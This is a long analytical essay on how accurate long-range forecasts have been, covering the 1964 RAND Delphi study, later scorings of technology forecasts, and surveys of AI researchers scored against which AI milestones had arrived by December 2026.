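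The state of NASA's programme at the time supports Gordon and Helmer's explanation that the specialists had a firm timetable in mind. *From Mercury to Mars*, by Faget and Purser of NASA, described the Mercury and Gemini spacecraft and the Apollo landing as approved, and an orbiting station, a lunar base and crewed flights to the planets as only under study. The Moon landing came within the panel's range. Stations have since flown, but the lunar base and the planetary flights still have not happened more than four decades after the dates the panel gave them.

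Even the RAND panel's more distant dates resemble plans of the time. In November 1964, according to Science News' *Setting sights on Mars*, the Space Sciences Board, which advised the government, recommended uncrewed flights to the planets between 1971 and 1985, with crewed flights as soon as possible afterwards. The panel's median date for a Mars landing, between 1984 and 1990, fits that schedule, though this does not prove that the panel copied anyone's plan.

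### How a question moved by forty years

The automation panel's original question was when computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on Earth. The median answer was 2030, and at least a quarter of the panel thought it would never happen. The question about the IQ-test machine came later.

The organisers then replaced the question with the one about IQ tests, and the median fell by 35 years, to 1995. They explained "comprehends" only later, so that explanation accounts for at most the last five years of the decline.

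Helmer (1967), in *Analysis of the Future*, used this item to illustrate the Delphi method. He wrote that the first answers ranged from 1975 to 2100, that the panel then exchanged reasons, and that the median moved to a much earlier date, presumably because of convincing arguments. He did not mention that the wording had changed, so a reader relying only on his account would have credited persuasion with a shift that came mostly from asking an easier question.

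The panel's answer to the harder question has so far held up better than its answer to the easier one, the IQ-test forecast, which was 36 years early. The date it gave for the harder question, 2030, has not yet arrived, and in 2026 few people would call it absurd.

The same thing happened to an item about drugs that control personality. Its median went from 2050 to 2000 to 1983 as the organisers specified that the drugs should be non-narcotic and finally added "other than alcohol". Antidepressants became very widely used in the late 1980s and 1990s, so the forecast became more accurate. The item on repairing hereditary defects was reworded less. Its median went from 1993 to 2000 and stayed there, which was also an improvement. Three items are far too few to say whether the later rounds helped.

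### Was the method at fault?

In 1974 Harold Sackman, a psychologist at RAND, attacked the Delphi method, which RAND had made famous. He argued that Delphi studies ignored the ordinary standards of survey research by not sampling experts from a defined population, not testing their questions properly, and rarely checking whether a second panel would give the same answers. He also distrusted the agreement they produced, because showing dissenters the majority's view and making them explain themselves tends to push them towards that view, whether or not it is right. He wanted organisations to stop using conventional Delphi until someone had shown that it worked.

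The 1964 study gives him a good deal of support. Between rounds, the typical quartile range shrank to five-eighths of its original width. Helmer explained that having to justify an extreme answer caused people "without strong convictions" to drift towards the median. This would narrow the range even if the median date were wrong. For fusion, for example, the upper end of the final range was 2000.

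Gordon and Helmer, who organised the study, had anticipated some of this. They conceded that emphasising the median was not entirely fair to a panellist with an unusual view, who might turn out to be right, and that they should have pressed panellists harder for their reasons. One respondent told them he would take one expert's opinion over that of several experts diluted by a crowd of competent guessers.

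Another panellist raised a more philosophical objection, that announcing a forecast can change the outcome and so make an honest forecast impossible. The reply used a function *f*(*x*), the chance that an event happens if someone announces its probability as *x*. If people work harder to prevent the event when the announced probability is higher, *f* falls as *x* rises, and *f*(*x*) = *x* at exactly one value. Suppose *f*(*x*) = 0.8 − 0.5*x*. Announcing about 53% then produces a chance of about 53%, so the forecast is true even though it affected the result. This shows that a consistent forecast exists, but not that a panel would find it or want to.

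Defenders of Delphi have mostly argued that the alternatives are worse. Helmer reasoned that governments will plan twenty years ahead anyway, and that without a proper theory of social change they must rely on somebody's intuition, so they should collect it carefully. He also cited a November 1965 exercise in which twenty members of a business faculty in Los Angeles forecast ten economic indicators for the end of that year and for 1966, and rated their own competence on each. The median answer of those who rated themselves highest beat the median of the whole group in about 13 of 20 cases. Chance alone would produce a result at least that good roughly one time in eight, so the evidence is encouraging at most.

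The difficulty with all such tests is that they need answers soon. Gordon recalls that RAND's early work on combining opinions used horse-racing tipsters, whose predictions anyone could check within a day. In *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, Dalkey and Brown (1971) tested whether results from general-knowledge questions carry over to forecasts, but they too used short-range ones. A method that works for next year's prices may fail for a Moon base, because experts forecasting the base must judge both a trend and whether anybody will still want it.

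Gordon's own defence is more modest. He writes that a Delphi panel is usually small and is not meant to predict what a larger population, or even another panel, would say. He sees its value in the ideas and in the reasons for extreme opinions. That answers Sackman's complaint about sampling, but it gives up the claim that readers of the 1964 report cared about most, that 1986 was a good estimate for fusion. If a different dozen experts might have said 2010, then the four-year gap between the panel's dates for fusion and the IQ-test machine was no guide to which would come first.

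## Are the famous failures typical?

The 1964 RAND study, Simon's predictions and von Braun's plan for Mars are all famous, and famous forecasts are a poor sample of forecasts in general because people remember the spectacular misses and the uncanny hits. Muehlhauser noticed that writers who think long-range forecasting is hopeless list a few bad failures, while writers who think it works list a few successes. A fairer test is to check every forecast in a document or set of documents. Several researchers have done this and found success rates from 14% to 76%.

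### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

Kahn and Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000* lists a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had eight experts rate each one from 1 to 5. A 1 was a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 was a good one that had come true, a 3 had not happened yet, a 4 was wrong, and a 5 meant the expert could not imagine what the forecasters had been thinking. About 45 of the hundred had an average rating of 2 or lower, which Albright counted as accurate.

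The rule is strict. A forecast that got a 2 from seven experts and a 3 from the eighth averaged 2.125 and failed. But Hines, who teaches forecasting at the University of Houston, scored the list himself and got a similar result. He judged that 49 of the innovations had clearly happened by 2000 and that another 25 had come close.

Accuracy depended heavily on the subject. Albright sorted the hundred forecasts into nine fields. In computers and communication about 80% were right, while in each of the others, including transport, health, materials and defence, fewer than about half were. The best-rated forecasts included satellite broadcasts direct to homes and the widespread use of computers in business. The worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Albright argues that the computing forecasts did well because equipment was already getting steadily better and cheaper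 in 1967, and falling costs let more people experiment, which kept the trend going. But he offered this explanation after seeing the results, and electricity demand also had a steady trend in 1967.

Whether 45% is a bad score depends on how sure Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that one could find a responsible opinion giving each innovation "a great likelihood" of arriving before 2000, and that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred to happen. His evidence is the book's next list, 25 "less likely" possibilities that Kahn and Wiener called even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds from 1 to 5 up to 5 to 1 are probabilities from 17% to 83%, so each of the hundred innovations on the main list should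 have had a probability above 83%.

On a more charitable reading, Kahn and Wiener only agreed that 90 to 95 of the innovations had a great likelihood, which might mean a probability anywhere from 65% to 90%. They would then have expected at least 59 of these to arrive (90 × 0.65) and perhaps as many as 86 (95 × 0.9), plus a few of those they doubted. The 45 that arrived are still too few. The forecasts look well calibrated only if we also count Hines's near misses, for a total of 74. Muehlhauser's reading is more natural, because Kahn and Wiener described the second list as "substantially less likely" than the first.

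Checking whether a larger share of the first list than of the second came true would also directly test the forecasters' relative confidence, but Albright's panel scored only the first list.

### Weapons, and 761 other forecasts

Forecasts about military technology split the same way as Albright's. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five publications of the 1990s, including a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged the forecasts, giving partial credit, and the average score was 0.76. Forecasts about gathering and handling information averaged 0.87, while those about guns, armour, vehicles and other physical systems averaged 0.65. Forecasts about sensors scored 0.95, and those about weapons fired at a visible target scored 0.50. If half credit counts as success, a difference this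 large between information and physical systems would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

The overall score is generous in one respect. The scientists counted a forecast as true if, by 2020, a working system had passed its tests, gone on sale or entered experimental use anywhere in the world, even if the forecast had the year wrong. But Kott and Perconti deleted the forecasts' original caveats and changed "possible if research goes well" to "will be available", which counts against the forecasters. Both men held senior posts at the Army Research Laboratory, which had an interest in showing that long-range forecasts can guide research spending.

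*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) did check the year, and found much lower success rates. It counted a forecast as successful only if the actual wait was within 30% of the predicted one, so an event forecast for ten years ahead had to happen in seven to thirteen years. By Kott and Perconti's account, 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead met this standard, but only 14% of longer ones did. Of the nine attributes tested, only the time horizon and the method made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods got the most dates right, while experts had the most forecasts whose events had happened at all. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are better at judging whether something will happen and quantitative methods at judging when. Forecasts about computers and robots again did better than the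 rest, and Fye and colleagues could not explain why.

Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, repeated the exercise for Open Philanthropy on forecasts at least ten years ahead. She found 761 forecasts clear enough to assess in 16 documents, including the 1964 RAND study, *The Year 2000* and several reports by NASA and the United Nations. Her team could determine the outcomes of 435 of them, and 152 of those (35%) met the 30% rule.

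This time the horizon made little difference. The success rate was 34% for forecasts ten years ahead, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. This is partly because the rule allows a ten-year forecast a window of six years and a thirty-year forecast a window of eighteen, so similar success rates mean larger errors in years at longer horizons. Forecasts about the economy did worst, at 18%, and those about population did best, at 41%. Technology forecasts succeeded 37% of the time.

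Forecasts that extended a measured trend succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for those that relied on expert opinion, but 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from the 1964 RAND study. Mullins was in effect comparing one panel with a few reports, and about half of the trend forecasts in those reports concerned the growth of cities. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about experts in general. Still, her data cast doubt on experts' ability to judge whether something will happen, because only about a third of the events they forecast in her collection had happened at all, the lowest share for any method.

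Mullins has no evidence that the RAND panel did better than chance on dates. She concluded that every method had beaten random guessing, which she calculated would succeed 21% of the time, but her test could only show that a method was clearly worse than guessing. The experts succeeded 17% of the time once she had removed the most extreme errors, which was not far enough below 21% to fail the test.

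Open Philanthropy warned readers not to draw major conclusions from the study it had funded, partly because Mullins treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. In 1978 forecasters expected 55.2% of Canadian women of working age to be employed in 1990. The actual figure was 58.5%, so the forecast seems decent, but Mullins's team scored it as a failure because the rate had reached 55% in 1985, too early for the 30% rule. The rule also doesn't make sense for the correct forecast that fusion would not be a significant energy source in 2000.

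### Japan's surveys

Japan has the longest continuous record. Its government has run a Delphi survey roughly every five years since 1971, asking experts about the next thirty years. In 2009, twelve panels reviewed the more than 4,000 topics in the first five surveys and judged that about 70% had come true, fully or in part (Yokoo 2011, *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*). The panels did not compare predicted dates with actual ones, because it was often hard to determine the year a development arrived.

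Accuracy varied by field and horizon, but all five surveys used the same method, so they can't show whether method matters. Information technology was among the best fields for topics that had fully come true, while energy and transport did badly. Topics the experts expected sooner were more likely to come true. The panels most often blamed technical difficulty for the failures. Cost was also a major obstacle in energy, transport and space. In communications, an alternative had often made the forecast technology unnecessary.

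Yokoo's most useful evidence on the order of milestones is the topics that came true early. In the 1992 survey, experts expected 46 life-science topics to come true after 2010, and by the end of 2009 the panels judged that 29 of them already had, at least in part. Energy and space also had many distant topics, but only one or two came true early. Ranking milestones by the 1992 dates would therefore have placed much of biology too late relative to energy and space. The RAND panel had made much the same mistake with gene repair and fusion.

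Individual topics show how this happened. Just before scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, a Japanese panel predicted that livestock would be cloned from body cells in 2015. A median doesn't reflect the expectations of the few people who know of an imminent breakthrough. The predicted date for preventing the spread of cancer got later with every survey. The 1977 panel expected it in 1993, and the 1992 panels, which considered it under two fields, expected it in 2007 and 2011, so the expected wait hardly changed.

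### One list, two scores

A 70% success rate is hard to interpret because it depends on how much of a topic has to come true before it counts. For example, one topic predicted that human efforts would help to balance the Earth's heat budget, and the Japanese panels marked it as partly realised by 2009. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) separates full from partial successes about twenty years after each survey. For the first survey, 28% of topics had fully come true and another 36% had partly come true. For the fifth, the figures were 10% and 58%, although some of its topics were not yet due.

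The table gives a strict and a lenient score for four sets of forecasts.

| Forecasts | Strict score | Lenient score |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's innovations, scored by Hines | 49% clearly happened | 74% happened or came close |
| Kott and Perconti's military forecasts | 76% average credit | 89% pointed to a promising line of research |
| Japan's fifth survey | 10% fully came true | 68% fully or partly came true |
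| Ray Kurzweil's predictions | 7% | 86% |

The last row concerns an inventor who predicted ever-faster progress in computing and medicine. The higher figure comes from his admirers and counts predictions as correct even if they came true a year or two late. The lower one comes from a sceptic who regraded the same list. Suppose a futurist predicts that within ten years people will create most of their text by speaking to computers. If dictation software is on sale by then but nearly everybody still types, a lenient judge might count the prediction as correct, while a strict one would not.

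The same sceptic graded other people on Wikipedia's list of futurists and gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Several others, including Alvin Toffler, had mostly made predictions too vague to score. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, reached a much milder conclusion in 2022 about the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He considered a scoring of their predictions and thought the record acceptable. In 2014 the press had praised Asimov's 1964 predictions about life fifty years on, but Kott and Perconti knew of nobody who had calculated what share were right.

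The two men disagree partly because they looked at different people. Both the writers and Wikipedia's futurists were included because they were famous, so neither group is a sample of ordinary experts. The two men also disagree about what success rate to expect. If half of a writer's predictions about a world decades away come true, one reader will see a coin toss, while another will see real insight, because most specific claims about the distant future are false. Someone can also score well by making only safe predictions. The sceptic gave one economist 100%, mostly for betting against other people's rash forecasts.

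In the table, changing only the scoring rule moves the score by 13 to 79 percentage points. So we can't tell from Albright's 45% and Kott and Perconti's 76% whether the forecasters of 1967 were worse than those of the 1990s. Comparisons within one study are safer, because the same judges applied the same rule to every item. Albright, Kott and Perconti, and Fye and colleagues all found that forecasts about computing or information did better than the rest, and the Japanese panels found much the same for topics that had fully come true. That agreement is the best evidence in these studies, and it holds under both harsh and generous scoring.

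### Muehlhauser's seven reasons

Muehlhauser had hoped to learn from this record how far to trust long-range forecasts, but concluded in 2019 that it was little help. Three of his seven reasons clearly apply to the 1964 study: vague wording, few stated probabilities, and no baseline for judging how hard the questions were.

He also found that even precise forecasts can be impossible to check. In 1967 forecasters expected about 232 million Americans aged 14 or over in 2000, but the two sources Mullins's team found for the actual number disagreed substantially, and one counted from age 15. Forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, because as far as he could tell nobody connected with the best-known studies had ever checked them. The Japanese government did check its forecasts, but the organisers chose the panels that assessed them. Comparisons of forecasting methods rarely isolate the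 effect of the method, as Mullins's experts illustrate. It is also hard to know whether old forecasts resemble the ones people want to make now.

He thinks the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work comes closest to avoiding these problems. Tetlock asked experts for probabilities on carefully worded political and economic questions. His calibration scores imply that the experts' probabilities missed the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points for forecasts one or two years ahead, and by about 16 for those he called long-term, which mostly looked three to five years ahead. So accuracy fell less over that range than people often suppose. But five years is much shorter than the waits for fusion or a Moon base.

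Kott and Perconti raise a problem that is not on Muehlhauser's list. Scorers check only the predictions forecasters made, so they never mark anyone down for what they failed to foresee. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* gives computers and wireless telephony as examples of technologies that did better than even some of their promoters expected. A forecaster who predicted neither success could still score 100%.

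Muehlhauser's objections cast serious doubt on any single figure for how often long-range forecasts come true. They cast less doubt on the difference between fields, because vague wording and weak incentives affected forecasts about aircraft as well as those about computers. But a prototype is probably easier to build for an information system than for a new vehicle, so a rule that accepts prototypes may favour forecasts about information systems.

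### A statistical baseline

The missing baseline is easiest to find for the economy, where records go back 150 years. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, used 136 series covering ten quantities, such as growth in income per person, inflation and interest rates, in up to 18 countries. They fitted six simple statistical models to the first 48 years of each series and forecast the average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years. Then they moved forward a year and repeated this until the data ran out. Each forecast was a range that should contain the outcome 68% of the time.

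For quantities that tend to return to a usual level, such as economic growth, one good model assumed that each year's figure moves partway back to its long-run average. In the middle half of the tests, its ranges contained the outcome 61% to 80% of the time at 10 years and 53% to 78% at 25. Interest rates drift more, and the best model for them used the current rate as its forecast. Its ranges typically contained the outcome 58% to 77% of the time at 10 years, and the results at 25 years varied more. None of the six models was well calibrated at 50 years.

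Kahn and Wiener and the RAND panel were all much surer than their results justified. The statistical ranges did better than these human judgements because their width was based on how much each series had varied in the past, while the experts had to guess how wrong they might be.

The comparison with the panels is indirect, though, because no panel forecast the same quantities. An average over 25 years also smooths out booms and slumps, so it is easier to forecast than the year of a single event. Lunsford and West learned which model suited which quantity by looking at the results, which a forecaster in 1920 could not have seen. And nobody can fit these models to a first fusion plant or a first Mars landing, because neither has a 150-year data series.

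## Do AI researchers put milestones in the right order?

Nobody has a 150-year data series for AI milestones either, so forecasters usually ask the people who build the systems. Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, has done this four times since 2016. She and her colleagues asked about dozens of tasks at once, and most of the dates forecast in the first survey have now passed.

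### Who answered, and what they answered

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed researchers who had published at NIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. Of the 1,634 contacted in May and June 2016, 352 (21%) replied. They had fewer citations on average than a sample of non-respondents (about 2,700 against 4,500) and had spent two or three fewer years in the field. These differences probably matter little, because neither citations nor seniority predicted how soon a respondent expected human-level AI.

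Grace repeated the survey in 2022, and 738 people answered (a 17% response rate). In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues expanded it from two publication venues to six for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and 2,778 people answered (15%). According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers paid respondents and kept the invitation vague so that people with strong views on AI would not be the only ones to answer. Over 1,000 researchers answered a fourth wave in December 2024.

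The 2016 list had 32 milestones, and each respondent saw only a few of them. Most had much tighter definitions than Gordon and Helmer's items. Folding laundry, for example, meant doing it as well and as fast as the median employee of a clothing shop.

The organisers asked half the respondents for the number of years until a milestone had a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. They asked the others for the probability that it would be feasible within ten years and within two longer periods. Grace and her colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and used the year when the average curve crosses 50% as their headline date. This date can differ by several years from the median date, which Alexander used to score the survey.

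### Alexander's score in 2023

Alexander judged that, as of the summer of 2023, the 2016 researchers had predicted six milestones too late and six too early, and he concluded that they had no consistent bias. They were exactly right in expecting a machine to write a good high school history essay in 2023 and to play poker well enough to win the World Series in 2019.

Eight milestones were late by the dates in his table, which is slightly worse than his summary suggests. Three of them were reached within about a year of the forecast date, and the other five, including Angry Birds and laundry, had not been reached.

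The 2022 researchers did much worse. Nine milestones came earlier than they expected and none came on time or late. Eight of the nine fell outside the researchers' 90% confidence intervals. Some of the milestones had already been reached when the survey was taken. A program called Pluribus had beaten top professionals at poker in 2019, but the 2022 median for that milestone was 2027. Grace had kept such items so that the two surveys would match, and Alexander wondered whether respondents had found them strange and assumed they had misread the question.

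ChatGPT came out about three months after the 2022 survey closed, and his judges ruled that it reached five milestones that AI had not yet reached when the researchers answered. The researchers had expected those five to take between four and ten years, and confusion about past achievements can't explain that error.

He also compared the order in which the 2022 researchers expected the milestones with the actual order. The correlation was between 0.1 and 0.2, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship.

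### The 2016 list in December 2026

Several more of the milestones can be judged now that another three and a half years have passed. The table gives the 2016 median answers, as Alexander lists them, and his arrival dates up to 2023. "Open" means that no public result clearly meets the survey's wording. The last column gives another date that a reasonable judge might choose.

| Milestone | Median date in 2016 | Arrival | Other reading |
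|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2019 | |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players | 2020 | open | 2019, in exhibition matches |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | open | |
| Sort unfamiliar objects into classes | 2020–21 | 2021 | |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes | 2021 | open | |
| Learn to sort very long lists of numbers | 2021 | 2022 | |
| Answer factoid questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2022 | |
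| Fold laundry | 2021–22 | open | |
| Do telephone banking | 2022 | open | |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2023 | 2024 | |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | |
| Recognise an object seen once | 2024 | open | 2023, though nobody ran the exact test |
| Beat the best Go players on equal training | 2024–25 | open | |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2021 | |
| Rebuild a filmed scene from a new angle | 2026 | 2021 | |
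| Transcribe speech | 2026 | 2022 | |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2022 | |
| Answer questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2022 | |
| Explain its own moves in a game | 2026 | 2022 | |
| Outrun people over 5 km on two legs | 2026 | 2026 | |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 2026 | open | 2025, for ordinary listeners |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2026 | open | 2020, for 57 games |
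| Play a random new game like a novice | 2026 | open | |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2026 | open | |
| Compose a US Top 40 song | 2026 | open | 2025, on a specialist sales chart |
| Fake a new song by a given artist | 2026 | open | 2023, for the voice alone |
| Learn to translate speech from subtitled films | 2026 | open | |
| Work out the physics of a virtual world | 2026 | open | |
| Translate a new language from one document | 2036 | open | |
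| Write a New York Times best-seller | 2046 | open | |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2051 | 2025 | |
| Prove theorems worthy of top journals | 2066 | 2026 | open, if it must also choose the theorems |

Four of the dates are later than Alexander's article. The translation date comes from a 2024 study by Jianhao Yan and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 made about as many errors as junior professional translators. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a model that scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics contest so hard that the typical entrant scores close to zero. In April 2026 a two-legged robot built by the phone maker Honor ran a half-marathon in Beijing in about 50 minutes, a pace fast enough to beat any human over 5 km. The 2026 theorem proofs are discussed below.

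AI has clearly not reached some of the milestones still listed as open. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 call-centre jobs in 2025 because of a new voice bot, then reversed the decision within weeks. No public result since 2023 changes Alexander's verdict that the Angry Birds milestone is unmet.

The 32 milestones make 496 pairs. In 136 of them, neither milestone has arrived. In another 73, the researchers gave both milestones the same date, and in 19, both arrived in the same year. Of the remaining 268 pairs, the researchers put 152 (57%) in the right order and 116 in the wrong order.

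That is barely better than guessing. Random guesses about 32 milestones would reach 57% about one time in seven if every pair could be scored, and more often with this many pairs missing. The result does not depend much on disputed items. Taking every earlier date in the last column raises order agreement to 62%, and counting theorem proving as open gives 61%. Grace and colleagues' headline dates, which combine both question formats and separate most of the tied items, give 58%. The RAND panel also scored 58% on milestones about twenty years away or more, but the AI researchers were mostly forecasting ten years ahead or less.

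Another test of relative confidence gives a similar result. Grace and colleagues calculated that 20 of the 32 milestones had at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. By December 2026, half a year after that period ended, 10 of those 20 (50%) had arrived, as had 5 of the 12 (42%) that the researchers considered less likely. With the more generous dates, the shares are 70% and 58%. The researchers had a fair idea of how much AI would achieve in a decade, but very little idea of which milestones it would reach.

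More than half of the wrong pairs (61 of 116) involve five milestones that the researchers expected by 2022 but that have still not been reached: StarCraft, Angry Birds, the 20-minute Atari test, laundry and telephone banking. According to Grace (2017), respondents gave Angry Birds a 90% chance of being reached within six or ten years, depending on the question format, but both periods have passed.

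The researchers' game forecasts can reasonably be defended, because the survey asked when beating the best Angry Birds players would be feasible, not when it would happen. The 2023 wording defines "feasible" as within the power of one of the best-funded laboratories in under a year, if it chose to try. Such laboratories have little reason to try. Leaving the six unfinished game tasks out of the scoring raises order agreement to 67%, which still means one pair in three is in the wrong order. But a feasibility forecast can't be proved wrong if nobody tests it, and anyone who uses such forecasts to decide what to prepare for needs to know what will be built.

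### Theorems before laundry

The largest mistake concerns mathematics. In 2016 the median researcher expected machines to fold laundry by about 2021, beat the best Angry Birds players by 2020, and prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals by 2066. The gap of about 45 years between laundry and theorems was one of the widest on the list, so their predicted order looked like one of the safest.

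The researchers did revise the date. In 2022 they put theorem proving at 2037 and the Putnam at 2027, by Alexander's table. But they also put laundry at 2027 and Angry Birds at 2024, so the order stayed the same. In the December 2024 wave the median respondent thought that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054, as Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports. (The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of these.)

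That took less than two years. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and by October AI had settled hundreds of other open problems. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, and Alpöge found the proof with the company's model, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

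The milestone in the 2016 survey requires a little more than this. Machines had to prove such theorems "routinely and autonomously" and also come up with the theorems. The hundreds of solved problems are good evidence for "routinely". But Alpöge guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis, so that proof alone would not show autonomy, and people had posed the problems, in some cases more than a century ago. A strict judge could therefore decline to count the milestone as met. That would be a weak defence of the 2016 ranking, though, because hardly anyone in 2016 can have expected machines to prove the Riemann hypothesis before they could do the laundry.

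Robots now fold laundry, but more slowly than a shop employee. In 2025 Dyna Robotics reported that a robot had folded napkins for 24 hours at roughly 60% of a person's pace, and napkins are easier to fold than shirts. Michie's 1973 remark that a trip to the tobacconist was harder for a machine than a trip to the Moon would have been a better guide to this pair of milestones than the median forecast of 352 machine-learning researchers.

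### One event with two dates

Grace and her colleagues also asked when machines would outperform people at all work, and they worded the question in two ways. Most respondents estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The others estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that somebody could build machines to do any job better and more cheaply than people.

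Machines beating people at every task and machines being able to do every job are nearly the same event. A job consists of tasks, so the date for jobs should be no later than the date for tasks. The researchers' date for jobs was decades later.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

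This is a framing effect, a change in people's answers caused by how a question is asked. In 2023, one group of 1,714 answered about tasks and a separate group of 774 answered about occupations, so the difference doesn't mean that any respondent contradicted themselves. But the organisers assigned people to the groups at random, so a difference this large must come from the questions.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know which part of the wording is responsible for the gap between the two sets of answers. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first estimated when four particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, would be automated, and then thought of a job likely to be among the last to go. Somebody who has just pictured one of the hardest jobs to automate may well give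 a later date. An analysis on AI Impacts' site, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combines the two sets of answers and gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That range conveys the uncertainty much better than either median.

The two formats for asking about dates also produce different answers. In 2023, people who named years put machines that beat humans at every task 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put them 34 years away. In a 2019 survey of 296 researchers, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) found in *Forecasting AI Progress* that those who named years gave timelines 57% shorter. On the 2016 list, the median respondent thought either 28 or 16 milestones were more likely than not within ten years, depending on the format. Psychologists had already documented the effect, but nobody has shown which format gives more accurate forecasts,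 so Grace and her colleagues average the two.

Question format should have little effect on the order of milestones within a single list, because each person answers in one format throughout, which shifts all their dates the same way. Comparing dates from different questions can mislead. In 2016 North American researchers put the automation of their own job, AI researcher, about 124 years away, but machines that beat people at every task only 74 years away. For Asian researchers the figures were 109 and 30. Taken literally, these forecasts mean machines would do everything better than people for half a century or more before they could do AI research. That order reflects how the questions were worded, so the published dates can't be used to rank the two milestones.

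### The same distance whatever the year

Alexander thinks the 2016 and 2022 results differ because respondents choose a wait that sounds right for how hard a task seems, rather than really forecasting a year. He suggests they choose about three years for an easy task, five to ten for one of medium difficulty, and around fifty for a very hard one. He compares this to Platt's law, the joke that human-level AI is always thirty years away.

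If people answer this way, a panel's accuracy depends mostly on when someone asks it. Suppose a task sounds as if it will take six years, and AI achieves it in 2023. A panel asked in 2016 will predict 2022 and miss by one year, while a panel asked in 2022 will predict 2028 and miss by five, though both know equally little about when the task will be achieved.

Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the median milestone's predicted date moved three years later. It would have moved six years if respondents had given the same wait both times. For some milestones the wait barely changed. It was ten years in both surveys for the 5 km race, and for a laundry-folding robot it was about five and a half years in 2016 and five in 2022.

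The 2016 answers look more like round numbers than forecasts. For 15 of the 32 milestones, the median answer was 2026, exactly ten years away. Those 15 include transcribing speech, assembling LEGO, writing a hit song and deducing the laws of a simulated world. Anyone who had thought about each one separately would probably not have given them all the same date. AI had reached six of the 15 by the end of 2022 and reached one more in 2026, while eight remain open.

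Forecasts of human-level AI don't fit the pattern as well. The forecast date for machines that beat people at every task moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, so the wait shrank from 45 years to 38. In 2023, after ChatGPT came out, it fell to 24 years. But when Zhang and colleagues asked 49 of the 2016 respondents again in 2019, their combined forecast moved later, from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people that could be chance.

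A stock answer still has some value for ordering milestones because it reflects how hard each task sounds. In 2016 that worked reasonably well for some comparisons. Researchers thought playing poker was easier than writing essays, and writing essays easier than proving theorems, and AI achieved all three in that order. But how hard a task sounds is a poor guide to whether the next advance will make it easy. Large language models made a dozen quite different tasks easy at about the same time.

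### Superforecasters and expert panels

Expertise in AI may not make someone a good forecaster. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics, in tournaments connected with Tetlock's research. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, brought 80 of them together with 89 experts for a four-month tournament on catastrophic risks. According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons, and competed for prizes for accuracy and persuasive argument. This took far more effort than filling in a 12-minute questionnaire.

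The superforecasters expected slower progress in AI than the experts did. Their median date for an advanced system that would pass four demanding tests was 2060, while the experts' was 2046. Those forecasts can't be scored yet, but in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* the institute scored four others that could be checked by 2025. Three were about AI systems' scores on standard tests, and the fourth was about when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to progress as fast as what happened.

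| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold medal by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

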